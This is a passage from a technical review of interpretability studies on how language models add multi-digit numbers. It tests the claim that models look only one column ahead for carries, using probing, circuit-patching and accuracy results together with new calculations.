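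The smaller models also fail near these totals, but the totals here include the incoming carry, so the counts don't isolate sums like those in DS3 and DS5. With random digits, about 19 percent of columns have a total of 9 or 10, but the digits themselves add to 9 in only about 10 percent of columns. A model that was equally unreliable in all columns with a total of 9 or 10 would make almost half of these errors where the one-column rule predicts none. Sorting the same wrong answers by the sum of the digits alone would show whether the newer models behave like Mistral, which had trouble only when the digits added to 9.

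Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, mainly on sums of three long numbers, and found that errors were most common where a small change in the columns to the right would change the carry. Of 705 mistakes that Qwen3-4B made at the fifth digit of the answer, 657 were off by one. The rule predicts errors of this size, but so does any explanation based on misjudged carries. Neither study compares sums that share their upper digits and differ only further right, so neither repeats the test that the DS3 and DS5 accuracies allow.

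## What probes and interventions show inside the models

Accuracy on DS3 and DS5, the two sets of sums in which the tens digits add to 9, suggests that Mistral and both Gemma-2 models use some information from the units when they write the hundreds digit. Measurements inside the models could show where this information is and how it reaches the answer. Baeumel and colleagues interpret both their probing experiment and their intervention as evidence that models look only one column ahead, but neither experiment tests directly for a carry from the units.

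### Reading the answer's digits in advance

The one-column rule began as an explanation of the probing results. Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B sums of two three-digit numbers, with no solved example in the prompt. They trained linear probes for every layer on 4,500 of these sums. The probes were trained to read each digit of the answer from the activations at the last prompt token, just before the model wrote the hundreds digit.

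In Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, probes read only the hundreds digit with high accuracy. Probes for the units digit were right less than 24 percent of the time in every layer, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Probes for the tens digit did notably better. The first version of the paper, which used Gemma-7B, reports the same 24 percent limit.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models do not use the units when they write the hundreds digit, including any carry that passes through the tens. They take the better result for the tens digit as a sign that the models do use the next column, so they propose a lookahead of one.

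In Llama-3, which has to produce all three digits at once, the probes read every digit with high accuracy. This shows that linear probes trained on this many sums can find the units digit in a model that represents it.

### What the units probe leaves open

When a model writes the hundreds digit, all it needs from the units is whether they add to 10 or more, and it needs this only when the tens add to 9. In 246 + 155, the units add to 11, so a model could represent the carry without representing the 1 that ends the answer.

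Information about the carry would help a probe very little in predicting the units digit of a sum. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 produce no carry, and their most common final digit is 9, which comes from ten pairs. The other 45 produce a carry, and their most common final digit is 0, which comes from nine pairs. A probe that could read the carry perfectly but nothing else about the units would do best by predicting 9 when there is no carry and 0 when there is one. It would be right for 19 of the 100 pairs.

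An accuracy below 24 percent is therefore compatible with a model that always encodes whether the units produce a carry. Baeumel and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it greatly weakens their inference. The low accuracy does show that the models have no easily readable copy of the units digit at that point, which is evidence that they don't compute the entire answer before they begin to write.

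The tens probe can indirectly test for the missing carry, because a carry from the units raises the tens digit of the answer by one. If a model's activations contained the sum of the two tens digits but nothing about the units, a probe could do no better than predict the tens digit without a carry, which would be correct for about 56 percent of the sums in this test. A score above 56 percent would therefore mean that information from the units had reached the last token. Baeumel and colleagues don't compare their results with this threshold.

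The position of the probes also limits what they can detect. All of them read activations at the last token of the prompt, but the model processes the operands' digits at earlier tokens. It could add the units there and pass on only whether they produce a carry, in which case the probes would not detect the units digit at the last token.

### Probes trained on carries

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, took a more direct approach and trained probes to read the carries themselves in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The prompts looked like "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and the probes again used the activations at the last token. For sums of three-digit numbers, Yan trained a separate yes-or-no probe for the carry out of each of the units, tens and hundreds columns. Half the sums in each test had a carry, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

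All three carries became readable at about the same depth. Probe accuracy began to climb steadily around layer 14 of 32 and was close to its maximum by about layer 19. The individual digits of the answer became reliably readable only after about layer 28.

Yan also used the "logit lens", which converts an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 32, several layers after the carries were readable.

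The units probe is the most informative of the three about lookahead, because nothing can carry into the units. Its success means that the activations distinguish sums whose units carry from sums whose units don't. High accuracy on the tens carry is harder to interpret. With random digits, the tens add to 9 in 10 percent of sums, and the units carry in 45 percent of those. A probe that used only the tens digits, and assumed no carry when they added to 9, would be wrong in 4.5 percent of sums. Yan reports peaks of 95 percent or more for most of the study's probes, and up to 99 percent. A probe could reach 95 percent on the tens carry without any information from the units, but not 99 percent.

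Yan's results show that a pretrained model of about the same size as Mistral can make the units carry available before it writes anything. Baeumel and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B got every sum in DS3 and DS5 right, which supports this. But Llama-3 has to determine all three digits in one step, so it needs the units carry for the tens digit even when the hundreds digit doesn't depend on it. Mistral and Gemma-2 can leave the tens digit until the next step.

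Yan found that the general order of stages largely held in other models, including a version of Mistral-7B. That order describes when different kinds of information become readable, and it doesn't establish that Mistral holds the units carry when it writes the hundreds digit. Yan also cautions that the probes don't show whether the model uses this information. Showing that would require an intervention.

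### Neurons that respond to one column

The intervention by Baeumel and colleagues relies on groups of neurons identified in a separate paper. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched the MLP layers, which process information at each token, for neurons that respond to the digits in one column. They call such a group a digit-position circuit. They did not search the attention layers.

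They gave each model 1,000 additions with three-digit operands and answers. No column in any of these sums produced a carry. For a given column, they grouped the sums by their pair of digits. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong together in the units, because each has 7 + 1 in that column. They then gave every neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activity differs between groups with how much it varies within them:

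F = Σ n(μ − m)² / Σ nσ²

The sums run over all digit pairs. For each pair, n is the number of prompts, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity. The neuron's mean activity over all prompts is m. A score of 0.5 means the digit pair accounts for a third of the variation in the neuron's activity, and a score of 1 means it accounts for half. Baeumel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and treated every neuron above the threshold as part of the circuit.

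Researchers tested the circuits by running two sums through a model and copying one circuit's activity from the second run into the first. In their illustration, the first sum is 347 + 231 = 578 and the second is 261 + 512 = 773. Copying the units circuit's activity changes the first answer to 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other two digits of the first.

The swap worked fairly often in the three models that write up to three digits per token (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B). When the two sums shared their first operand, it produced exactly the intended answer in 15 to 68.5 percent of additions, depending on the model and column. The circuits are large, however. In Llama-3-8B, on average 60.3 percent of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belong to one of the three addition circuits.

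Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit per token, gave a different result for each column:

- **Hundreds:** The circuit contained 70 to 90 percent of the MLP neurons per layer on average, and it continued to the final layer.
- **Tens:** The circuit was large from layer 28 to layer 31, then shrank sharply.
- **Units:** There was no circuit, because no neuron reached the threshold.

This resembles the probing result, in which the hundreds digit was strongly represented, the tens digit was represented for a time, and the units digit was nearly absent. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit may determine whether a carry affects the hundreds digit. They cite the earlier probing experiment as support, while the later version of *The Lookahead Limitation* cites the circuits as support for the one-column rule. The two interpretations are therefore not independent,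 although the measurements are separate.

The absence of a units circuit is also weak evidence against a units carry, because the researchers selected neurons using only sums without carries. A neuron that activates only when the units add to 10 or more would have stayed inactive in all 1,000 sums and could not have reached the threshold, even if it tracked the units carry perfectly.

For the same reason, the search would have missed a neuron that responded only to a carry from the tens, so the neurons in the tens circuit must respond more broadly to the tens digits. The search therefore provides some evidence that Gemma-2-9B has no comparably broad response to the units, although weaker responses spread over many neurons could also fall below the threshold.

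### Changing a carry in Gemma-2-9B

Baeumel and colleagues next tested whether the tens circuit in Gemma-2-9B affects the hundreds digit. They used 200 pairs of sums. In each pair, the base is a sum without carries, and the source is a sum whose tens column carries into the hundreds. Their example is:

| Sum | Hundreds digits add to | Tens digits add to | Units digits add to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
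| Base: 347 + 231 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 578 |
| Source: 347 + 482 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 829 |

The experiment goes as follows:

- Run the source through the model and record the activity of the tens circuit in layers 28 to 31.
- Run the base, but replace the activity of the same neurons with the recorded values. The rest of the model receives the base as usual.
- Compare the probabilities of the possible first digits with those in a normal run of the base.

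Without the replacement, the model should begin its answer with 5. If the tens circuit transmits the carry, the replacement should make the model behave as though the tens had produced one and begin with 6. If the replacement also copied the source's hundreds digits, the model would tend to begin with 7, or with 8 if the carry were included.

The probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8, so almost all the lost probability went to the digit that a carry would produce. A general disruption of the model would probably have spread the probability over several digits. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemma-2-9B uses these neurons to account for a carry from the next column.

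The change is also only about half as large as it could be. Gemma-2-9B answers nearly all carry-free sums correctly, so it probably gave the original digit a probability close to 100 percent before the intervention and about half that afterward. Some information about the tens may reach the answer through neurons below the threshold, attention or other layers. Baeumel and colleagues used the threshold they considered optimal, 0.5, which may make the effect look somewhat larger than it would in a new test. They also don't report what happens when they replace an equally large set of other neurons.

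The same kind of experiment had a different result in Llama-3-8B. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the tens circuit's activity during 347 + 231 with its activity from 347 + 482. The answer 528, which has the new tens digit but no added carry, gained the most probability. The carry-adjusted answer, 628, gained much less. They also copied the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415, whose units add to 12. This mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit without its carry, over 582. They concluded that Llama-3 probably processes carries separately from the digits.

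The difference may come from what each model writes at each step. Llama-3's next token includes the tens digit, so its tens circuit can supply that digit while other neurons handle the carry. Gemma-2-9B writes the tens digit one step after the hundreds digit, so while it is producing the hundreds digit, the tens matter mainly for whether they carry. Other language models may therefore not share Gemma-2-9B's direct carry circuit.

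### Why the intervention doesn't establish a limit

In Baeumel and colleagues' example, the source's tens digits add to 12, so they produce a carry regardless of the units digits. The intervention thus shows that the model has a path for information about the next column, but it doesn't rule out a path for information from further right.

A model that looks ahead two columns would also need to detect carries from the next column, as would one that adds every column correctly or one that makes the noisy continuous estimate proposed by Wen and colleagues. All three could respond to the replacement in the same way, so the result doesn't favour the one-column rule over these alternatives.

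Gemma-2-9B is also an awkward model for demonstrating a strict limit, because it handles carry chains best of the three single-digit models in the final tests. Its accuracies on DS3 and DS5 are hard to explain if it uses nothing beyond the tens to compute the hundreds digit. If it does use the units, either a second path supplies that information or the tens circuit receives it before affecting the hundreds digit.

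The intervention's publication history is another reason for caution. The first version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, from February 2025, contains no intervention. The copy hosted by the German Research Center for AI, where the authors work, describes it in a separate section and mentions it in the abstract. The abstract in the November 2025 workshop proceedings is similar but leaves out the intervention. This suggests that the circuit section may not be part of the published paper, although the abstract alone isn't enough to be sure.

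### An intervention on the units

Matched pairs like 246 + 152 = 398 and 246 + 155 = 401 would make a cleaner test of the models' answers and would also suit an intervention. The tens digits add to 9 in both sums, and only the carry from the units changes the first digit from 3 to 4.

The researchers would first run both sums normally and compare the probabilities of 3 and 4. Under the one-column rule, each probability should be the same for both sums, so any difference would have to come from the units.

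To trace the path of that influence, researchers could then replace the activity of the tens circuit in layers 28 to 31 during 246 + 152 with its activity from 246 + 155. If the model's hundreds digit shifted from 3 toward 4, the tens circuit would be transmitting a carry that already depended on the units. The circuit that Baeumel and colleagues call a direct carry circuit would then be the last part of a longer calculation.

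If the replacement had no effect but the two normal runs still differed, the information would have to pass through other activations. Researchers could look for it by replacing other neurons, the outputs of attention layers, or activations at earlier tokens, including the units digit of the second operand. These tests would also address the main gap in the search for digit-position circuits, which covered only MLP neurons and only sums without carries.

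A second pair of sums would serve as a control. In 236 + 152 = 388 and 236 + 155 = 391, the units change in the same way, but the tens digits add to 8, so the carry stops at the tens and the first digit should remain 3. If the same replacement moved the model toward 4 here too, the neurons would be influencing the hundreds digit by some means other than a correctly calculated carry.

Researchers could also search for a carry variable without choosing individual neurons in advance. They can train a method to find a subspace, which is a small set of directions in a model's activations. The method looks for a subspace where replacing only the activity along those directions changes the answer as a different carry would. This could find a carry signal even if it were spread over thousands of neurons.

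The choice of sums would matter greatly in this search. Two candidate variables are whether the tens digits add to at least 10 by themselves and whether the tens column sends a carry. With random operands, these differ in only 4.5 percent of sums, those in which the tens digits add to 9 and the units carry. A subspace that followed the first variable would therefore look almost as successful as one that followed the second. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to train and test the method mostly on sums in which the tens digits add to 9, such as 246 + 152, where the units don't carry, and 246 + 155, where they do.

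## Sums of many operands

Baeumel and colleagues proposed the one-column rule mainly to explain why language models do so badly at adding many numbers. They conclude that accuracy on sums of two to eleven operands falls "precisely at the rate the heuristic predicts".

### How far accuracy falls

The final version of their paper plots the results for Mistral-7B, the two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B, but it prints few of the values. The first version has a full table, with Gemma-7B in place of the Gemma-2 models. Baeumel and colleagues report there that the models got the following percentages of whole answers right without a solved example:

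| Operands | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 15.1 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Llama-3 performs well on three operands, but its score drops 36 points when a fourth is added. A solved example in the prompt raised Gemma-7B's score on four operands to 54.5 percent but barely changed the other two models' scores.

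A model that followed the one-column rule exactly would do much better than this. In a four-digit answer, it would sometimes have to guess the thousands and hundreds digits, but never the tens or units, because nothing carries into the units column. With five operands and random digits, it would get each of the two uncertain digits right 80 percent of the time, and therefore about 64 percent of whole answers. The three models got between 15 and 26 percent. With ten operands, a model following the rule would still get about 30 percent of answers right, but none of the three models reached 2 percent.

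### The leading digit

Baeumel and colleagues test the rule on the leading digit alone because whole answers can go wrong in many ways. In the final version, they call their prediction "a very precise upper bound" for Mistral and both Gemma-2 models, but note that the models fall short of it with eight or more operands. They suspect that training included too few such sums, and say this needs further investigation.

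The plots of the leading digit have no printed values, but the first version's table lists the hundreds digit. These are the same digit in the two-operand problems, but usually not with more operands. If the operands are random numbers from 100 to 899, the sum reaches 1,000 in 89 percent of cases with three operands and 99 percent with four. The leading digit is then the carry out of the hundreds column, and a model can often get it right from a rough estimate of the sum.

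The difference hardly matters for the rule, since the model has to predict one carry from one column in either case. The table below compares the published prediction with the percentage of hundreds digits that each model got right, again without an example.

| Operands | Predicted by Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
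| 3 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 72.3 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| 7 | 71.9 | 50.7 | 35.7 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 43.6 | 15.8 | 66.0 |
| 9 | 61.0 | 29.6 | 11.6 | 60.6 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 58.6 |
| 11 | 54.0 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 57.0 |

On these figures, the shortfall starts well before eight operands. Mistral is 5 points below the prediction with three operands and 21 points below with seven. Correcting the prediction for how often each column sum occurs lowers it to 90 percent for three operands and 70 percent for seven. This removes most of the gap at three operands but very little of the gap at seven.

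Under the rule, accuracy also can't fall below 50 percent, because the model chooses at random between two carries, one of which is always correct. Mistral falls below 50 percent with eight operands and Gemma-7B with seven. From nine operands on, Gemma-7B is about as accurate as picking one of the ten digits at random. Misjudging a carry by one can't produce accuracy this low.

With one solved sum in the prompt, the prediction fits better for small numbers of operands, but it is no longer an upper bound on accuracy. Gemma-7B got 96.5 percent of hundreds digits right with three operands and 90.7 percent with four, both about three points higher than predicted.

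Llama-3 matches the prediction most closely of the models in the table, staying within two and a half points of it from five to nine operands. Baeumel and colleagues leave it out of this comparison because it writes up to three digits in one token. But there is good evidence that Llama-3 doesn't follow the rule. With three operands it got 99.0 percent right, while a model with a one-column lookahead could average at most 96.6 percent on random digits, as calculated below. With six operands it got only 16.3 percent of tens digits right, although the rule predicts no errors there.

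Llama-3's curve may have a different cause. If a model only estimated the size of the sum, and its estimate became less precise with each added operand, its hundreds digits would also get steadily worse. The noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose could have this effect if the noise grew with the number of operands.

### The units digit

Because nothing carries into the units, a model that can add the units digits should get the last digit of the answer right, however short its lookahead. The same table shows that Mistral and Gemma-7B don't:

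| Operands | Mistral-7B, units digit right (%) | Gemma-7B, units digit right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| 6 | 32.9 | 21.3 |
| 7 | 22.8 | 11.0 |

An unfamiliar prompt isn't the reason. Even with a solved example, Mistral got only 50.6 percent of units digits right with five operands.

Errors caused by a wrong first digit could account for some of the decline, but probably not most. With five operands and no example, Mistral got 72.3 percent of hundreds digits right but 49.4 percent of units digits. So at least 22.9 percent of its answers had the right hundreds digit and the wrong units digit.

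The simplest explanation is that these models have trouble adding five or six single digits in one step. If they can't total the units reliably, they probably can't total the tens or hundreds either. The one-column rule assumes that both of those totals are correct and attributes all errors to the carry. Llama-3 adds the units more accurately than these models, getting 95.9 percent of units digits right with four operands and 79.5 percent with six.

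### Does a short lookahead predict the decline?

If a model could total every column perfectly and its only weakness was a lookahead of one column, its accuracy with many operands would depend heavily on how it guesses.

The published prediction assumes that when the carry is undecided, a model picks either of the two possible carries with equal probability, but it could instead pick the more likely one. The calculation below is new and, like the earlier ones, assumes that all digits are random.

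Take three operands, and suppose the model is about to write the hundreds digit. It can see the tens digits but not the units. By Holte's formula, the carry from the units into the tens is 0 with probability 0.22, 1 with probability 0.66 and 2 with probability 0.12. What the model should do depends on the last digit of the tens column's sum:

- **0 to 7:** Even a carry of 2 wouldn't bring the column to the next ten. The carry into the hundreds is certain, and the model makes no error.
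- **8:** Only a carry of 2 from the units brings the column to the next ten. The model should bet against it, and will be wrong 12 percent of the time.
- **9:** A carry of 1 or 2 is enough. The model should bet on it, and will be wrong 22 percent of the time.

Each last digit occurs in a tenth of sums, so the error rate is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.034, and the model gets 96.6 percent of hundreds digits right. If it chose by coin toss for those two last digits, it would get 90 percent right.

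In both 164 + 275 + 158 = 597 and 168 + 275 + 159 = 602, the tens digits add to 18, so the model predicts that the units won't carry 2 and begins its answer with 5. This gives the correct first digit for the first sum but not for the second, where the units add to 22.

The same strategy has a simple form for any number of operands. Let m be the median of the incoming carry c, meaning the middle value of its distribution (1 in the case of three operands). Choosing the likelier carry amounts to assuming that the column receives m:

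predicted carry = ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

If the column actually receives c, this prediction is wrong for exactly |c − m| of the ten possible last digits of t. With m = 1 and c = 2, for example, it is wrong only when t ends in 8. Averaging over all values of c gives the error rate:

error = (mean of |c − m|) / 10

In words, the error is a tenth of the average distance between the incoming carry and its median. No other guess based on the next column's sum does better. The table shows the percentage of hundreds digits that a model with L = 1 gets right using this strategy and using a coin toss.

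| Operands | Carry undecided (% of sums) | Coin toss | Likelier carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 90.0 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 85.0 | 95.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 80.0 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 50 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
| 7 | 60 | 70.0 | 93.9 |
| 8 | 70 | 65.0 | 93.8 |
| 9 | 80 | 60.0 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 55.0 | 93.1 |

A model that picks the more likely carry is slightly more accurate with three operands than with two, and it is still about 93 percent accurate with ten. Its accuracy on the thousands digit with ten operands is about 92 percent, because the carry into the hundreds then comes from two columns instead of one and varies a little more.

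The accuracy stays high because most carries fall within a narrow range. With ten operands, the carry from the units column can be anything from 0 to 9, but it is 3, 4 or 5 in 90 percent of sums. A tens column whose sum ends in 9 before the carry is added will therefore almost certainly reach the next multiple of ten, and one whose sum ends in 2 almost never will. The formula behind the published prediction assigns both a 50 percent chance. Only sums ending in 5 or 6 leave much doubt, and even then the better guess is right about 70 percent of the time.

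So the steep decline in the published prediction comes from the coin toss. A one-column lookahead alone would lower a model's accuracy by about two and a half points as the number of operands rises from two to ten. A measured curve that matches the prediction is therefore weak evidence for a short lookahead, and a short lookahead can't explain a measured drop to 16 percent.

There is also some reason to doubt that a model would choose between possible carries at random. Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to whatever usually comes next, and at the low temperature that Baeumel and colleagues used, a model nearly always writes the digit it rates most probable. So a model with plenty of practice and a one-column lookahead should come close to the figures for always choosing the likelier carry. A model with little practice might guess much more crudely, but then the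 lack of practice would explain the decline.

These guess rules can be distinguished with sums of three operands but not with sums of two, for which their predicted accuracies differ by only half a percentage point. With three operands, a model that chooses between the two possible carries with equal probability should get half of the hundreds digits wrong when the tens digits add to a number ending in 8 or 9. A model that picks the likelier carry should get 12 percent wrong when that number ends in 8 and 22 percent wrong when it ends in 9. Baeumel and colleagues don't sort their many-operand errors by this last digit.

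### Running totals

These calculations assume that a model adds column by column. It could instead add number by number, keeping a running total as it reads the prompt. For 13 + 24 + 41, it would work out 37 by the time it reached the second plus sign and then add 41. Each step would add only two numbers, so no carry would exceed 1, which would avoid the larger carries that make many-operand sums difficult for the one-column rule. Errors would instead come from failing to maintain the correct total.

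Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, looked for running totals of this kind. They first asked a range of models to add 2 to 14 numbers between 1 and 100 without writing out any steps. The smaller models could add two or three numbers, but their accuracy was close to zero by eight. The larger models stayed above 50 percent up to eight numbers and still got some sums of eleven or more right. These accuracies are slightly overstated, because the researchers replaced any answer they couldn't parse or that was off by more than 200 percent.

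Chen and colleagues then trained probes on activations at each plus sign and at the equals sign in Qwen-72B, an open model about ten times the size of Mistral-7B. Each probe classified the running total as one of ten possible values. In the model's later layers, the best accuracy was 100 percent at the second plus sign, 99 at the third, 74 at the fourth, 62 at the fifth and 37 at the equals sign. They conclude that the model keeps a running total, which degrades with every step.

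An unreliable total would make every digit of the answer less accurate, including the units digit, whose errors a short lookahead can't explain. Mistral's results roughly fit this pattern in experiments by Baeumel and colleagues, where its units accuracy falls by between a sixth and a third of its previous value with each added operand from the third to the seventh.

The probes are weak evidence, however, because they were small neural networks with a hidden layer, not linear classifiers, and could have done part of the addition themselves. Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test on sums of single-digit numbers. They stopped every token after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, so information about that number could only pass through that plus sign. Qwen-72B still got some sums right, but far fewer than usual. This shows that the first plus sign can pass on the first number,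 but not that later plus signs hold totals, because at the first plus sign there is nothing yet to add.

Another of their results fits poorly with a running total. They probed for partial sums to find the order in which the model adds four numbers, a + b + c + d. The sum of the last two numbers became readable first, then the sum of the last three, then the whole sum. They take this as evidence for step-by-step addition, but a running total would grow from the front, as a + b and then a + b + c. The sum b + c + d can't be represented at any plus sign, because d comes after all of them.

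Later work on smaller models gives evidence against running totals. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B needs running totals to add three numbers from 0 to 100. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they prevented every token from carrying information about the others. For the next two layers, they let only the last token read the rest of the prompt, and then they cut it off again. The token for the second number never had access to the first, so it couldn't hold their sum. The restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of the problems that the full model got right.

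Mamidanna and colleagues also found attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that each attended mainly to one of the three numbers. This suggests that Llama-3 collects the operands separately and adds them all at the end. However, the experiment shows only that the model can add the numbers without a running total, since an intact model might also compute one.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that every input token varied in the experiments, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt. Probes like those that Chen and colleagues used may therefore be decoding the operands when they appear to decode a computed total.

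Merin also replaced activations in two-step problems, where a second equation uses the value given by the first. In Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement covered all five tokens between the first equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer. If those tokens had carried the first result, the answer should have changed to match the new one, but it did so in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Replacing the token of one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88 to 90 percent of pairs. In a variant where the two problems had different answers, replacing the five tokens transferred the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of pairs, so Merin doesn't rule out that the model weakly carries some related information forward.

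Neither of these studies shows what happens in a long sum. Both tested sums of at most three numbers on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas Chen and colleagues found readable running totals in a model about nine times as large. A direct test would be to copy Qwen-72B's activations at the third plus sign from one sum into another that differs only in its first number, for example from 27 + 38 + 32 + 21 into 17 + 38 + 32 + 21. If the model relies on a running total, its answer to the sum that receives the activations should rise from 108 to 118.

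## Long numbers and long carry chains

A lookahead of two columns gives the same answers as a complete lookahead on sums of three-digit numbers. The answers can differ on longer numbers, because a carry can start any number of places to the right of a digit it changes if the columns in between each add to 9.

### What the rule predicts

The table shows how often, as a percentage, a model would get the first digit of each of four sums right if it picked between two possible carries with equal probability whenever the carry was undecided.

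| Sum | Columns adding to 9 after the first | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,122 + 25,133 = 42,255 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 14,712 + 25,513 = 40,225 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 14,472 + 25,553 = 40,025 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 14,447 + 25,555 = 40,002 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In every row, a column with 7 + 5 = 12 produces a carry that turns the first digit from 3 into 4. A model has enough information to determine the first digit as long as the run of 9s is shorter than its lookahead. Once the run is at least that long, the model can only guess, and more 9s don't make the guess less accurate. Accuracy on the first digit should therefore drop once and then stay level. Under the one-column rule that Baeumel and colleagues propose, the drop comes when the run is a single 9.

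The predicted accuracy on whole answers depends on whether the model uses the digits it has already written. On a strict reading of the formula, it does not, and it guesses separately at each digit whose next column adds to 9. In 14,447 + 25,555, it would make three guesses, each with a 50 percent chance of being right, and so have a one in eight chance of a correct answer. A model that uses its earlier digits needs only one guess. If it has begun with 4, the carry must have passed through every 9, so the next three digits must be 0. Its accuracy would stay at 50 percent however long the run of 9s was.

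The wrong answers to 246 + 155 described earlier favour the second reading, because models that wrongly began with 3 tended to continue with 9 and write 391. A test of long chains should therefore score the digit at the head of the chain separately from the whole answer.

### Why random sums rarely test long chains

Kim and No (2026) point out in *The Confidence Shortcut* that, with random digits, the chance that w columns in a row all add to 9 is 10^−w. A run of five therefore has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning at any given column.

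Even a large random test contains few long runs of 9s. Bie and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 problems and 505,000 columns. On average, such a set has about 440 runs of three or more 9s, 43 runs of four or more, and only four runs of five or more. Such a set can easily reveal a lookahead of one column, but it could hardly distinguish a lookahead of five columns from a complete one.

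In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote addition circuits with a known lookahead limit directly into the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, without training them. The circuit described in most detail works out which columns generate a carry and which pass one along, but only within a fixed window. According to the reports on all ten circuits, a run of five to eight columns that each add to 9 can make them fail.

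In November 2026, all ten circuits nevertheless scored 100 percent on a test of 3,000 random sums with up to 30 digits per operand. A test of that size contains an average of only 0.3 runs of five or more 9s, so a perfect score on random sums is compatible with a limited lookahead.

### Accuracy on long random sums

Random sums are a strong test of a one-column lookahead, because long sums almost always contain some columns whose digits add to 9. The following calculation is new and gives the highest accuracy that a model with L = 1 could reach on whole answers, however it guesses.

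As with three-digit sums, the best strategy is never to carry when the next column adds to 9. The answer is then wrong whenever a column that adds to 10 or more has a column that adds to 9 immediately to its left. This combination has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. If a(d) is the chance of a correct answer with d-digit operands, then:

a(d) = a(d − 1) − 0.045 × a(d − 2), with a(0) = a(1) = 1

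The same reasoning gives a ceiling for two columns of lookahead. The next table compares both ceilings with the results for Qwen2.5-7B in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025). This Yan is not the author of the carry probes. All figures are percentages of whole answers.

| Digits per operand | Highest possible, L = 1 | Highest possible, L = 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 |
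|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| 10 | 64.9 | 96.4 | 79.3 |
| 15 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 71.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B scores above the one-column ceiling at every length shown. It writes one digit per token, so multi-digit tokens can't explain the difference. The comparison assumes that the model answered without written working. In a separate condition, Yan and colleagues asked for an explanation before the answer, but a model can write one without being asked.

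The way accuracy changes with length doesn't fit a fixed lookahead either. The model's accuracy stayed at about 79 percent from 9 to 13 digits, while the ceiling for a one-column lookahead falls from 68 to 56 percent over that range. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy in the models they tested often fell at 4 to 6 digits and recovered at 8 to 10. A limited lookahead could never make longer random sums easier, because more columns mean more chances of an undecided carry.

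Rivadeneira Quintero found that a smaller model from the same family, the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B, got at most 2 percent of sums right at every length from 17 to 30 digits when it was told to reply with only the final number. A one-column lookahead would allow up to 46 percent at 17 digits, so most of this model's errors on long numbers must have some other cause.

In results from February 2026, Bie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with length, but not steadily. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro (with and without a code tool) and Gemma 3 27B. They removed commas and accepted a response if any number in it was the correct sum, so formatting doesn't explain the errors.

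Some later models are still less accurate on longer numbers. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested three model families on 44 combinations of number task and format, with numbers of ordinary length and then with longer ones. In the August 2026 results, accuracy fell from 76.6 to 40.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2 to 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on the longer numbers. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5 to 63.4 percent with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4 to 85.0 percent when it could reason at length first.

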